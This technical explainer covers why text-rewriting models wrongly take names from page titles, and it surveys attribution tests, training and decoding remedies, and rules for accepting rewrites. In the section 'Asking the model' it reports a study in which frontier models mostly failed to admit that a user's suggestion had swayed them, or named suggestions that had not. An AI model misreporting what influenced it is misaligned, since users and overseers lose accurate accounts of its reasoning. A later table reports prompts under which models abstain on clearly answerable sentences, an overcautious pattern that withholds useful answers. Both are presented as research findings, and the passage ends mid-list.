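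*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that adding a graph of attributions improved on five simpler methods in all 40 tests on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, by an average of 11%. These are relative gains on tests that alter the input, so they don't show that the scores are accurate enough to judge a single rewrite.

### Facts the model already knows

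A model's memory affects both these scores and title swaps, because removing a passage changes the output little if the model learned the same information in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared how four attribution methods, including ContextCite, ranked parts of the input before and after a model was trained on the information they contained. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) also reports that removing important sentences has a limited effect because models can write plausible text from memory.

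Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure because a passage that supports the answer can get a low score. When measuring reliance on titles, a low score may be correct, since the question is whether the title's words changed the output. But a low title score on a page about a famous person doesn't show that the model used the paragraph. Both parts could have low scores because the model remembered the answer.

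### Asking the model

The easiest method is to ask a model what it relied on, but current models answer poorly. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and asked them to end with a line naming anything they had relied on. To check the models' reports, the researchers asked each question four more times without the suggestion. When a model had originally given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential if the model repeated that answer at most once in the four trials, and as not influential if it did so three or four times.

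Nine of the models acknowledged influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55%, but it also named 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Its average accuracy on the two kinds of case was therefore (55 + 77)/2 = 66%, which matches the best result among the eleven models. Guessing would score 50%.

Zhou and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's score from 49% to 86% by fine-tuning it on statements corrected by this removal test. The model still made mistakes in about one response in six, mostly by confusing agreement with reliance. Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at reporting other kinds of influence, so a model trained this way would need separate testing on page titles.

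The removal check is useful when a service returns only text. A tester can generate the rewrite several times without the title and count how often the same name appears.

### Access and cost

| Method | Access | Work for one rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the title, the paragraph and both | Probability of a chosen output | Four scoring runs |
| ContextCite | Probability of a chosen output | About 32 scoring runs, or all combinations for a short input |
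| PECoRe with gradients | Weights and internal calculations | Two runs to find the words, then further calculations for each word |
| Attention | Internal calculations | One run |
| Gradients | Weights and internal calculations | One run and a gradient calculation |
| Repeated rewriting without the title | Text only | About five rewrites |
| Asking the model | Text only | One answer |

ContextCite's runs can be done in parallel, and one set covers every phrase in the output, but scoring the 868,000 Wikipedia sentences that Choi and colleagues prepared for their search system would take about 28 million runs. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes approximations that reduce the computation needed by methods that remove one part at a time. One is to replace the original model with a smaller one, but the paper finds that smaller substitutes give less faithful scores. A developer with many rewrites could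 measure the title's contribution first and use the methods that need more computation only for suspicious cases.

### When a large title contribution is a fault

The title should contribute many bits to "Elena Marsh joined Ruth Adler's laboratory in Vienna in 1929", because the model needs it to supply her first name. The same number of bits in "Elena Marsh was buried in Graz" would be a fault. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, so someone has to read the paragraph and decide whether it makes clear who the sentence is about.

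Deleting the title also removes the spelling of Marsh's first name, which makes "Elena Marsh" less likely even if the model's choice of person stays the same. To separate the two effects, a tester can add up the probabilities of all the ways to name each woman. Suppose these are the totals for the burial sentence:

| Input | Marsh | Adler |
|---|---|---|
| With the title | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Without the title | 0.08 | 0.85 |

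The odds are about 11 to 1 for Adler without the title and 1.7 to 1 for Marsh with it. The title multiplies the odds for Marsh by about 18, or 4.2 bits, and changes the model's choice from Adler, which is correct, to Marsh.

The same comparison can reveal reliance on the title even when the rewrite is correct. If "Ruth Adler" has a probability of 0.88 without the title and 0.55 with it, the title contributes −0.7 bits. The model still names the right woman, but it might choose Marsh if the paragraph were slightly harder.

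When there are too many rewrites to read, the tester can start with those where removing the title makes the model strongly prefer a different person. This doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but it only finds cases worth checking, because the model may also have misread the paragraph.

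## Ways to make a model use the paragraph

A developer whose model fails a title swap can change the training data, the input, the steps that lead to a rewrite, or the way the model picks its words. Researchers have tested several such changes, but mostly on other tasks and for other reasons.

### More sentences about secondary entities

If the main entity is correct in 80% of the training set's pronoun and noun phrase swaps, as assumed earlier, about 3,700 swaps refer to it and 900 refer to something else. A developer could use each of the 900 four times to make the two groups nearly equal. A model that relied only on how often the main entity was right would then have an average loss of 1.39 nats per replacement. That is 14% lower than the loss from guessing at random among five candidates, compared with 52% lower on the original data.

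Repeating training examples requires no new annotation. But T5-11B already went through the training set about 280 times, so it would train on each repeated example, including any mistakes in it, more than 900 times. It might memorize the answers instead of learning to find them in the paragraph.

New sentences would avoid this problem, much as Webster and colleagues balanced GAP by choosing its passages. Balancing the two groups would take about 2,800 new sentences, or 190 hours of work at the four minutes per sentence that Choi and colleagues' annotators needed. Practised people may be faster. In *A Question Answering Framework for Decontextualizing User-facing Snippets from Scientific Documents* (Newman, Soldaini and colleagues, 2023), five computer science researchers rewrote sentences from the same dataset, taking an average of 88 seconds per sentence. At that speed the job would take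 about 70 hours, not counting the time to find suitable sentences.

Balanced data may correct a model's answers without making it use the paragraph any better. In the earlier calculation, the model chose Elena Marsh because it started with odds of 16 to 1 in her favor and gave the evidence for Ruth Adler a weight of only 10 to 1. With balanced data, the starting odds would be 0.5/0.125, or 4 to 1, and the same weak evidence would put Adler ahead by 10 to 4. The model would then choose correctly, but it would also reject the main entity too often when the main entity is correct and the paragraph is slightly misleading.

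### Copies with swapped titles

A developer can also copy a training example, replace its title, and keep the human rewrite. The burial sentence would appear once under "Elena Marsh" and once under "Clara Whitfield", with "Ruth Adler was buried in Graz" as the answer both times. A model that takes names from the title gets the copy wrong, so training pushes it to use the paragraph instead. The only drawback is that training takes longer.

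This works only if the paragraph contains everything the rewrite needs. If a developer retitled the page "Clara Whitfield" and kept "Elena Marsh joined Ruth Adler's laboratory in Vienna in 1929" as the answer, training would reward the model for producing "Elena", a name that appears nowhere in its input. A program can prevent this by making a copy only when every word the annotator added appears in the paragraph or the section titles. Of the four human rewrites whose added words were counted earlier, the football and Gemini ones pass this check, and the two about the Charlie Puth song fail.

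In some of the copies, the new title should be the name of another person in the paragraph. If the paragraph never mentions any of the substitute titles, a model can learn to ignore only titles that don't occur in the paragraph and keep relying on all the others. It would then pass a test with unrelated titles but still write that Elena Marsh was buried in Graz.

Both changes to the data are proposals, and neither appears to have a published test on decontextualization.

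### Dropping the title at random

In *PEER*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2022) trained T5 models to edit text, using about five million changes that people had made to Wikipedia pages. They put the page title at the start of the input but removed it from a random 10% of examples. They did this so that the model would work on texts that lack titles, not to reduce its reliance on titles.

The same step would be easy to add to a rewriting model. The model would then have trained on inputs without titles, so tests that delete the title would be easier to interpret. The effect on title reliance is less certain, because the model can detect whether a title is present, and whenever one is, it is right as often as before. The model could learn to use the paragraph when the title is missing and copy the title the rest of the time. Swapped titles don't allow this, because nothing in the input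 marks them as false.

Some evidence suggests that a skill learned from incomplete inputs carries over to complete ones. Fernandes and colleagues trained translation systems on sentences and their context, but replaced random words in the sentences with a placeholder. The context was left intact, so the systems had to get more of their information from it. When tested on complete sentences, they still used the context more than systems trained normally, and the effect was larger when more words had been masked in training. Masking also improved the translation of pronouns. In one example, the systems had to translate "It always welcomes the misguided lamb" into German after a sentence about the Church. The system trained without masking chose the neuter "es", while the one trained with masking chose the correct feminine "sie".

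Masking words in a sentence differs from removing a title, because the masked sentence is still the main text to translate. The results make it plausible that removing titles would help, but this has to be tested on rewriting.

In 10% of PEER's training examples, Schick and colleagues also removed every sentence that the edit left unchanged, so that the model would learn to handle single sentences without context. A developer should be wary of copying this change, because in a rewriting dataset it would often leave the title as the only source of a name.

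Removing the title from every example would stop a model from copying it, but the model could then no longer expand "Marsh" to "Elena Marsh" or name the song in the sentence about Charlie Puth's video. Dropping the title occasionally can cause the same problem to a lesser degree if the answer contains words that only the title supplied, so the check for swapped titles should apply here too.

### Asking what is unclear before rewriting

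A model that rewrites a sentence in one step doesn't have to identify "she" separately. Newman and colleagues split the rewriting of passages from scientific papers into three steps. A language model writes questions about whatever a reader would not understand, answers them from the paper, and uses the answers to rewrite the passage. For the burial sentence, the question would be "Who is 'she'?" and the correct answer would be "Ruth Adler". A developer can check that answer separately to see whether a wrong name came from the answering step or the rewriting step.

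Newman and colleagues' prompt for answering questions includes the paper's title, abstract and section heading, so a model that relies on the title could still answer "Elena Marsh". Their prompt for rewriting has only the passage, the questions and the answers.

A possible fix is to have the model first try to answer each question without the title, and supply the title only if it finds no answer. For example, the model could answer "Who is 'she'?" from the paragraph, but it would need the title for "What is Marsh's full name?" The published prompt already allows "No answer" as a reply, but no one seems to have tested using it this way. The prompt for writing questions would also have to drop its instruction not to ask about people.

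The evidence for the three steps is weak. On scientific passages, the best version scored 0.146 on the part of SARI that covers added words. With a single prompt, GPT-4 scored 0.103, but an older model, text-davinci-003, scored 0.135. Two of the authors compared 60 sets of outputs and found the rewrites convincing in 38% of cases for the three steps and 33% for the single prompt. That difference could easily be due to chance. On Choi and colleagues' Wikipedia data, the three steps scored about one point lower than a single prompt. The procedure didn't noticeably help people with Wikipedia sentences either. It raised their average time from 66 to 110 seconds, and three of the five complained that writing out the questions was awkward for such a simple task.

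Newman and colleagues also gave the rewriting model questions and answers written by people, which raised its score to 0.527. Adding the title, abstract, section heading and paragraph lowered the score to 0.413. Annotators had written the reference rewrites from the same questions and answers, so the test favored a model given only those. The drop is therefore weak evidence that a model with the right answers is better off without the title.

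Human answers improved the score by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.08 for human questions, so answering is the step to test first. It is also the step where a model that relies on the page title would choose the wrong person.

*Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking* applies a similar idea to whole articles. A program lists every name, pronoun, noun and verb in a claim and writes a question about each. It then searches the article for relevant passages, answers the questions, and turns each answer into a statement. These statements replace the paragraph as the context for Choi and colleagues' model.

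The developers tested whether the rewritten sentences worked better than the originals as search queries for evidence. Relevant results made up 35.5% of the top three for the original sentences, 36.2% for rewrites based on the paragraph, and 36.9% for rewrites based on the generated statements. The gains are small partly because the system rewrote only 21 of the 149 sentences. Search results improved for 17 of those 21.

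On the invented page, the search step could fail. The question about "She" would be something like "Who was buried in Graz?", and the system looks for passages that share words with the question. But the sentence needed to answer it, about Adler's death, shares no important word with it. For a short paragraph, it would be safer to skip the search and let the model read all of it.

### Selecting the relevant parts of the paragraph

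Deng and colleagues work with discourse units, which are roughly clauses, instead of questions. They prompt a language model four times:

1. Divide the target sentence and the paragraph into units.
2. Identify the units of the target sentence that are unclear without context.
3. For each unclear unit, select the units of the paragraph that explain it.
4. Rewrite the sentence by clarifying the unclear units one after another.

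For the burial sentence, the first step might give these units:

- Marsh joined Ruth Adler's laboratory in Vienna in 1929
- Adler had founded it in 1921
- and died there in 1934
- She was buried in Graz

The last unit is the unclear one. The unit about a death is the best clue to who was buried, but it doesn't name the person who died. The name "Adler" is in the unit before it, and "Ruth" is in the first unit, so the model has to select all three. If it selected only the first unit, the rewriting step would have both women's names and no reason to prefer Adler. Dividing a paragraph into clauses can create more of the gaps that decontextualization is supposed to fill.

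The selection step may contribute little to the method's gain. With a plain prompt and the full paragraph, GPT-4o scored 0.373 on SARI. When Deng and colleagues also told it which units were unclear, the score rose to 0.485. Replacing the paragraph with the selected units raised it only to 0.488, and clarifying the units in sequence raised it to 0.499. Nearly 90% of the total gain came with the full paragraph still in the prompt, so a developer could get most of it by listing the unclear expressions first.

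The whole procedure takes about ten times as long as a plain prompt, and dividing the text into units accounts for most of that time.

### What the 2025 comparison measures

Deng and colleagues compared their method with others on Choi and colleagues' test set:

| System | SARI |
|---|---|
| T5-11B, fine-tuned | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, unit selection | 0.50 |
| T5-Base, fine-tuned | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unit selection | 0.48 |
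| Newman and colleagues' question method | 0.43 |
| Coreference system | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain prompt | 0.36 |

The question method does better than a plain prompt here, although Newman and colleagues found it slightly worse on the same dataset. The two papers used different prompts, and Newman and colleagues scored only the added words.

The table doesn't show which system relies least on the title, because GPT-4o never received one. The prompts in Deng and colleagues' appendix have slots for the sentence, the paragraph and the units, but none for a title. GPT-4o therefore couldn't copy the title, but it also couldn't use it when needed, which probably explains some of the errors the paper lists. In one sentence, the model left "The series" as it was, while the human version begins "The series 'Game of Thrones'". In another, it didn't specify that "each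 season" meant a season of the game *Clash Royale*. In both cases the missing name may have been only in the title.

SARI also partly measures how closely a system matches the annotators' habits. T5-11B learned from more than 11,000 of their rewrites, so it had many chances to learn how much they usually add. GPT-4o's plain prompt contained no examples, while the unit method used ten for each of its first three steps. Those examples may have shown the model what people tend to find unclear.

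As the John Marsh example showed, a correct rewrite loses points for adding words that the references lack. A system can also lose points for leaving out optional background. For example, Deng and colleagues list as an error a sentence about soil salinity that the model left unchanged. The annotator had defined both "soil salinity" and "soil", though many readers would not need those definitions.

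The differences between methods are smaller when the rewrites are used to answer questions. Deng and colleagues gave rewritten evidence to a program that answers questions requiring facts from more than one Wikipedia page. Its F1 was 85.7 with the original sentences, 86.3 with rewrites from a plain prompt, 87.1 with rewrites from T5-11B and 87.3 with rewrites from unit selection. The plain prompt trailed by only about one point, though its deficit in SARI was large.

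A total score is also a poor way to detect changes in title reliance because the title and paragraph usually agree. If they conflict in 5% of test sentences and a remedy raises accuracy on those from 60% to 90%, overall accuracy rises by only 1.5 points.

### Changing how the model picks words

Another approach adjusts the model's scores as it writes, without changing its training. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes one version, context-aware decoding, designed for models that rely more on what they learned in training than on the document they are given.

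At each step, the model scores every possible next token twice, once with the document and once without it. These raw scores are called logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. For a query x, a document c and a candidate token y, given the tokens already written, the adjusted score is

(1 + α) × logit(y | x, c) − α × logit(y | x).

This is equivalent to multiplying the probability of y by a factor that grows with the document's influence on it:

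p(y | x, c) × [p(y | x, c) / p(y | x)]^α,

and then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to zero gives the model's normal output. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for questions where the document contradicted what the model knew.

They tested it on passages like those Longpre and colleagues had made by replacing the answers to questions. LLaMA-30B gave the substitute answer 9.6% of the time normally and 37.7% with the adjustment. The gains were smaller for FLAN-T5, a relative of the model that Choi and colleagues used. Its 11-billion-weight version rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on the changed passages but fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the original ones, perhaps because its training had included that dataset. The adjustment can evidently do harm when there is no conflict. A follow-up, *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026), aims to prevent the "neutral regression"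 mentioned in its subtitle.

For a title-reliant model, a developer could contrast the full input with the title alone. With s for the target sentence, t for the title and c for the rest of the paragraph, the score becomes

(1 + α) × logit(y | s, t, c) − α × logit(y | s, t).

The adjustment boosts words that the paragraph makes more likely. If a name appears only in the title, as with "Elena" in "Elena Marsh", it should be about equally likely with and without the paragraph, so the adjustment would barely affect it. Coherence boosting, an earlier method that Shi and colleagues cite, also contrasts a full input with a shortened one. Applying the adjustment to titles is a proposal.

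The table below shows how it could work for two sentences beginning with "She". The probabilities are invented, and the adjusted values are not yet rescaled. Each cell gives Marsh first and Adler second.

| Who "she" is | Full input | Title alone | Adjusted, α = 0.5 | Adjusted, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | 0.60 / 0.35 | 0.90 / 0.01 | 0.49 / 2.07 | 0.40 / 12.25 |
| Marsh | 0.85 / 0.10 | 0.90 / 0.01 | 0.83 / 0.32 | 0.80 / 1.00 |

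Without the adjustment, the model names Marsh in both sentences and gets the first one wrong. With α at 0.5, it gets both right. With α at 1, it names Adler in both and gets the second one wrong. A model that sees only the title is unlikely to name Adler, so any mention of her in the paragraph counts as strong evidence for her. Too large an α would make the model favor other people over the one named in the title.

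The method roughly doubles the computation and requires access to the model's scores, which many commercial services don't provide. The title alone is also unlike the inputs Choi and colleagues' model was trained on. That model writes its feasibility label first, so the adjustment should start after the label. Otherwise it could change whether the model rewrites the sentence at all.

### Choosing a remedy

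Two groups of sentences show whether a remedy is worth using. In the first, the title and paragraph point to different people or things, as in the burial sentence. In the second, only the title gives the name. A good remedy raises accuracy in the first group and lowers it little or not at all in the second. If c and t are the shares of the two groups among the sentences a system has to rewrite, then

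change in overall accuracy = c × gain in the first group − t × loss in the second.

Suppose that c is 15% and t is 30%, and that a developer gets these results (all invented):

| Remedy | Correct when title and paragraph conflict | Correct when only the title helps | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 92% | – |
| No title in any input | 90% | 5% | −22.2 points |
| Copies with swapped titles | 84% | 89% | +2.1 points |
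| Contrast with the title alone | 88% | 84% | +1.2 points |

Removing the title works best on conflicts but is by far the worst method overall. Swapping titles beats the contrast method because it does less harm on title-only sentences, which are more common than conflicts. If the shares were reversed, with 30% conflicts and 15% title-only sentences, the contrast method would win by 6.0 points to 5.6. A developer should therefore estimate the two shares from the documents the system will process.

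The formula assumes that nothing changes in the remaining sentences, where the title and paragraph agree. FLAN-T5's loss on unchanged passages is a reason to test those sentences too. The formula also counts an unclear reference and a wrong name as equally bad, which may not suit every use.

The developer should choose settings such as α, or the share of titles to drop, on one set of pages and report results on another. If the model was trained on swapped titles, a title swap is no longer a fully independent test, because the model may have learned to recognize retitled pages. Better tests are sentences about secondary entities on correctly titled pages, and paragraphs edited so that a pronoun refers to someone else.

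The choice depends partly on access to the model. Someone who can train it could start with swapped titles, which need no new annotation and don't slow the finished system. Someone who can only prompt a commercial service can't change the training data and usually can't adjust the scores. Their most promising option is to have the model list the unclear expressions and resolve each from the paragraph, then give it the title only for those it can't resolve.

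## Deciding whether to accept a rewrite when the reference is ambiguous

Even an improved model will sometimes name the wrong person, so anyone who uses its rewrites has to decide which ones to accept. The overall error rate is a poor guide, because a title-reliant model makes most of its mistakes in one kind of sentence. Here is an invented batch of 1,000 rewrites:

| The sentence is about | Rewrites | Wrong | Error rate |
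|---|---|---|---|
| The main entity | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Another entity | 200 | 70 | 35% |
| Total | 1,000 | 110 | 11% |

The overall error rate of 11% averages two groups with very different rates. Sentences about entities other than the page's subject make up a fifth of the rewrites but account for 70 of the 110 errors, and a user who wants to know about Ruth Adler will mostly see rewrites of these sentences. If they made up half of the total, the same model would be wrong 20% of the time.

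The rewrites have to be grouped using the source, not the names they contain. "Elena Marsh was buried in Graz" looks like a sentence about the main entity. If 30 of the 70 errors were of this kind, sorting the rewrites by name would move them into the larger group, and the smaller group's error rate would seem to be 40 out of 170, or 24%.

### Why the rewritten sentence gives no warning

A sentence with the wrong name can still be grammatical. In the human evaluation of T5-11B, 88.0% of rewrites were fluent but only 67.5% were correctly decontextualized, so at least 20.5% were fluent but unclear or wrong. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, reports a similar gap. A language model scored claims from three extraction systems at 0.78 to 0.93 for fluency but only 0.33 to 0.52 for making sense alone.

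Readers of the original sentence, "She was buried in Graz", can tell that they don't know who "she" is. If the rewrite is "Elena Marsh was buried in Graz", they can't tell that the name was missing, so they have no reason to check it.

People also seem to prefer sentences that stand alone. Choi and colleagues showed raters two answers to the same question, an original Wikipedia sentence and a human rewrite of it. Raters preferred the rewrite 730 times and the original 426 times, and had no preference 364 times. The researchers asked them to imagine not knowing the answer, so they judged how useful and convincing each sentence looked, not whether the rewrite matched the page.

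Some fact-checking systems avoid rewriting claims. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) prompts a model to copy claims word for word, even implausible ones, so that the system doesn't check a "silently corrected paraphrase" instead. However, if a copied claim refers to someone only as "she", it remains unclear who is meant.

### Three kinds of sentence

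Whether to accept a name depends on what in the source supports it.

**The paragraph settles the referent.** In "She was buried in Graz", the correct name is Ruth Adler whatever the title is.

**Only the title shows who is meant.** Suppose another paragraph on the page about Elena Marsh begins "She was born in Leeds in 1902" and names nobody. The page is a biography, so "She" is Marsh, and a model is right to take her name from the title.

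Sometimes neither the page title nor the text settles who a pronoun refers to. Suppose a page about Marsh says, "Marsh and Adler published their results in 1931. She received the city's science medal that year." Either woman could have received the medal. Marsh is the better guess because the page is about her, but a rewrite that named her would present a guess as a fact.

Builders of dialogue systems make a similar distinction. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), which uses conversations about objects in a scene, treats an ambiguous phrase as needing a question only if the earlier conversation leaves two or more candidates. The earlier conversation narrowed an ambiguous phrase to one candidate only five times in the training data and never in the development or test data. Unlike a dialogue assistant, a program rewriting a published page usually has nobody to ask what a phrase refers to.

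For some of these phrases, no later turn narrowed the choice either, and the dataset's builders picked the "correct" object at random. Scoring the medal sentence against the name one annotator happened to choose would be similarly arbitrary, so anyone testing a rewriting model should avoid it.

### An acceptance procedure

The following procedure uses the title swap to decide which rewrites a person should read:

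1. List each expression that would be unclear without the page, and every person or thing in the title or paragraph that it could refer to.
2. Run the model once with each candidate's name as the page title, and leave the rest of the input alone.
3. If every output names the same referent, accept the rewrite made with the true title.
4. If the name changes or the reference stays unclear, check the source. Accept or correct the rewrite if the paragraph or the true title settles the matter.
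5. If the source doesn't settle it, keep the original sentence or abstain, which means leaving the sentence out.

| What settles the referent | Example | When the title changes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paragraph | "She was buried in Graz" | A good model still names Adler | Accept |
| Only the title | "She was born in Leeds in 1902" | The name should change with it | Accept Marsh after checking the page |
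| Neither | "She received the city's science medal that year" | The name may or may not change | Keep the original or abstain |

Prompts from recent systems could help with parts of this decision. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (2025) includes a prompt for listing every possible referent of "it" in a sentence about a bike rider who "clipped the wheel to the frame and checked it". *TriQua* (2026) includes a check of the extracted fact alone for pronouns and phrases such as "the study", before the source is consulted. This order makes it harder to overlook a gap that the source would have filled. *Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (2026) has a format for recording the ambiguous phrase, the chosen entity and the information used to choose it. If a rewriting system stored these three items, a reader could later find every name that was chosen only from a page title.

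An original sentence that stays in the collection should be stored with its paragraph. If a search page shows only "She was buried in Graz" under the heading "Elena Marsh", readers will mistakenly assume that "she" is Marsh, as a title-reliant model would.

A writer can sometimes state the uncertainty instead: "Elena Marsh or Ruth Adler received the city's science medal in 1931." *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts an answer as abstaining if it acknowledges an ambiguity, even if it then answers for each possible meaning. The sentence about both women gives less information than the original, so it isn't a valid decontextualization under Choi and colleagues' definition, but it is true if either woman received the medal.

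#### How much checking this takes

The batch has the same error rates as the model in the earlier title-swap example. With a competing title, that model's accuracy fell from 95% to 63% for main entities and rose from 65% to 94% for secondary ones.

If those rates hold and no sentence changes in the opposite direction, the swap changes 256 correct rewrites out of the 800 about the main entity, and 58 wrong ones out of the 200 others. Someone would have to check all 314 to find the 58 errors. The 686 rewrites that passed would still contain 52 errors, a rate of 7.6%.

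This is better than checking 314 rewrites at random, which would find about 35 errors, but it is a lot of work for a modest gain. Reading all 200 sentences about other entities would find 70 errors, though someone would first have to identify those sentences. A model that relied less on titles would produce fewer false alarms. Searching the rewrites for leftover pronouns with a program would also catch some of the errors that don't change with the title.

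#### How certain to be

Let p be the probability that the name is right, b the benefit of a correct rewrite over the original sentence, and h the harm of a wrong one. Accepting the rewrite is better than keeping the original when

p × b > (1 − p) × h, or p > h / (b + h).

Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that Marsh received the medal. If a wrong name does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold for accepting the rewrite is 0.5, and naming Marsh is reasonable. This might be the case for a search index that shows users the full page. If the harm is nine times the good, as it might be in a published fact-check, the threshold is 0.9 and the sentence should stay as it was.

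### What a stable output does not prove

A model can give the same name under every title without good evidence for it. It might name Marsh in the medal sentence because she comes first in "Marsh and Adler". To check, the tester can change the phrase to "Adler and Marsh" and run the model again. If the name changes, the word order decided it. The name can also stay the same across titles because the model misreads the paragraph the same way every time, draws on its training data about a famous person, or omits a candidate that the tester left off the list.

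Pronoun tests also suggest that stability is a weak sign of certainty. *Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on 1,930 sentences that each mention two people and then use a pronoun. In about half, the meaning strongly favors one person, as in "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question." In the others, the pronoun could refer to either person, as in "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon."

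The researchers asked each question three times and offered five answers, from "definitely" one person to "definitely" the other. GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times for 43% of the clear sentences and 40% of the ambiguous ones. Human annotators agreed with each other on 22% of the clear sentences and 9% of the ambiguous ones. Repeating a question was therefore a poor way to check whether GPT-4o had a good reason for its answer.

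They then tried prompts that let a model answer "ambiguous". These are some of the results:

| Who answered | Prompt | Right person in clear sentences | Ambiguity noticed in ambiguous ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Question only | 88% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Told to answer "ambiguous" if it is | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | "Wait, can the ambiguity here be resolved…?" | 5% | Over 99% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Question only | 90% | 4% |
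| Llama 3.1 70B | Asked to stop and consider whether there is enough context | 61% | 44% |
| o3 | Told to answer "ambiguous" if it is | 42% | 73% |
| People | Five-answer survey | 77% | 78% |

No prompt worked well for both ambiguous and clear sentences. Given only the question, GPT-4o usually guessed when the reference was ambiguous. When the prompt mentioned ambiguity, it abstained on many sentences it could otherwise answer. The reasoning model o3 followed the same pattern. In a rewriting system, a prompt that mentions ambiguity would prevent most guesses but leave many clear sentences without a name.

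The comparison somewhat favors people. Their answer "probably Matthew" counted as correct for a clear sentence and as noticing the ambiguity for an ambiguous one, whereas under most of the prompts a model could only name a person or say "ambiguous". The test sentences are also short and built from templates, and newer models may do better.

Shore and colleagues suspect that training rewards confident guesses and gives no credit for saying that an answer is unclear. Choi and colleagues' T5 can output an "infeasible" label instead of a rewrite, but it seldom does, and a user couldn't tell from the label that two candidates remained.

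Models' accuracy also varied by gender. With the five-answer survey, GPT-4o chose the expected answer for 52% of clear sentences with male names and pronouns but 35% of those with female ones. People scored 53% and 49%, respectively. A developer should therefore test an acceptance rule on sentences with male and female names and pronouns.

A model that scores well on a standard test may still resolve references poorly elsewhere. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) found that language models did well on common benchmarks but often failed under slightly different conditions. Benchmarks also define coreference differently and can rank the same models in different orders. The safest way to set a threshold is to check a sample of the documents the system will process.

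### When a name is too little or too much for fact-checking

Many fact-checking systems split a text into short claims and look for evidence about each one. A rewrite with the right name can still cause a wrong verdict if two people share that name. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. The text being checked is about a Swedish footballer, but evidence about another Ann Jansson can make the claim look true.

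Adding "the Swedish footballer" helps identify her. Adding that she was born on 6 May 1957 and played for Hammarby IF identifies her even better, but many documents about her won't mention those details, so they no longer support the whole claim. Gunjal and Durrett therefore want a rewrite that identifies the people, things and events in the claim and, among the rewrites that do so, is supported by the most documents. They call the result a molecular fact, in contrast to the "atomic" facts that other systems extract.

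GPT-4 Turbo produces these rewrites in two steps. First, it identifies the claim's subject and uses its own knowledge to judge whether several people or things share that name. If so, it picks a type of detail that would distinguish them, such as profession, birth year or location. Second, it rewrites the claim using that type of detail and the surrounding text.

#### How often added detail causes trouble

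To measure the harm from excess detail, Gunjal and Durrett took 812 claims from answers written by ChatGPT. They rewrote them with a simple prompt and with a stricter one from SAFE, an earlier fact-checking system, and then did the following:

1. They used a program to find rewrites that contained at least two separate facts. "The album was released in 2018" had become "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018", which also says that it is a compilation.
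2. They had a language model write an article that supported the answer's other facts but left out one of the added ones, such as the album being a compilation.
3. They looked for cases in which the article supported the original claim but not the rewrite.
4. They read those cases and decided whether the added detail had been necessary.

The third step flagged 3.9% of claims for the SAFE prompt and 13.4% for the simple one. Many of the added details were necessary, as when "All taxes must be paid by April 15" became a claim about the United States. Gunjal and Durrett removed those cases, which left 1.7% and 9.6%.

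The chance of at least one such rewrite grows with the number of claims in an answer. With 15 claims and independent errors, it is 1 − 0.983¹⁵, or 23%, at the lower rate and 78% at the higher one. But the researchers wrote the articles to leave out the added fact, so these percentages show how often a problem could arise and don't estimate its frequency with real documents.

#### Results for people with the same name

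The second experiment used 726 claims from computer-written biographies of people who share a name, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on a document about the right person. The researchers also judged 25 rewrites from each method by hand.

| Version of the claim | Average words | Correct verdicts | Correct on unsupported claims | Minimal / too much detail / ambiguous |
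|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic, not rewritten | 7.6 | 68.7% | 22.4% | – |
| Simple prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 33.6% | 16% / 56% / 28% |
| SAFE prompt | 9.9 | 73.4% | 31.9% | 24% / 0% / 76% |
| Molecular | 15.0 | 74.7% | 38.8% | 52% / 24% / 24% |

All three kinds of rewriting helped. The molecular method did best on claims that people had labeled unsupported, but only about 116 of the 726 claims were unsupported, so its lead over the simple prompt there was about six claims. The simple prompt did better overall. The best evidence for the molecular method is the hand check, in which about half of its rewrites had the right amount of detail, but the sample was only 25.

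For unchanged claims, 16.2% of all verdicts were wrong because documents about several namesakes seemed to support a true claim. Molecular rewriting lowered this to 9.2%. But the share of verdicts in which the system found no support at all for a true claim rose from 1.8% to 4.8%, as one would expect from added detail.

In Wikipedia titles such as "We Don't Talk Anymore (Charlie Puth song)", the words in brackets may supply the right amount of detail without the model having to rely on its memory. A rewrite that copies the name should usually copy that detail too. Neither the brackets nor the molecular method would help with the medal sentence, because both names are already distinctive and it is unclear which woman received the medal.

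### Deciding before extracting a claim

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, criticize the molecular method for making the model choose an answer and for relying on what it remembers. Their system, Claimify, can refuse. It processes each sentence of an answer together with the question and nearby sentences:

1. **Selection.** A language model drops sentences that contain nothing verifiable, and removes opinions from the others.
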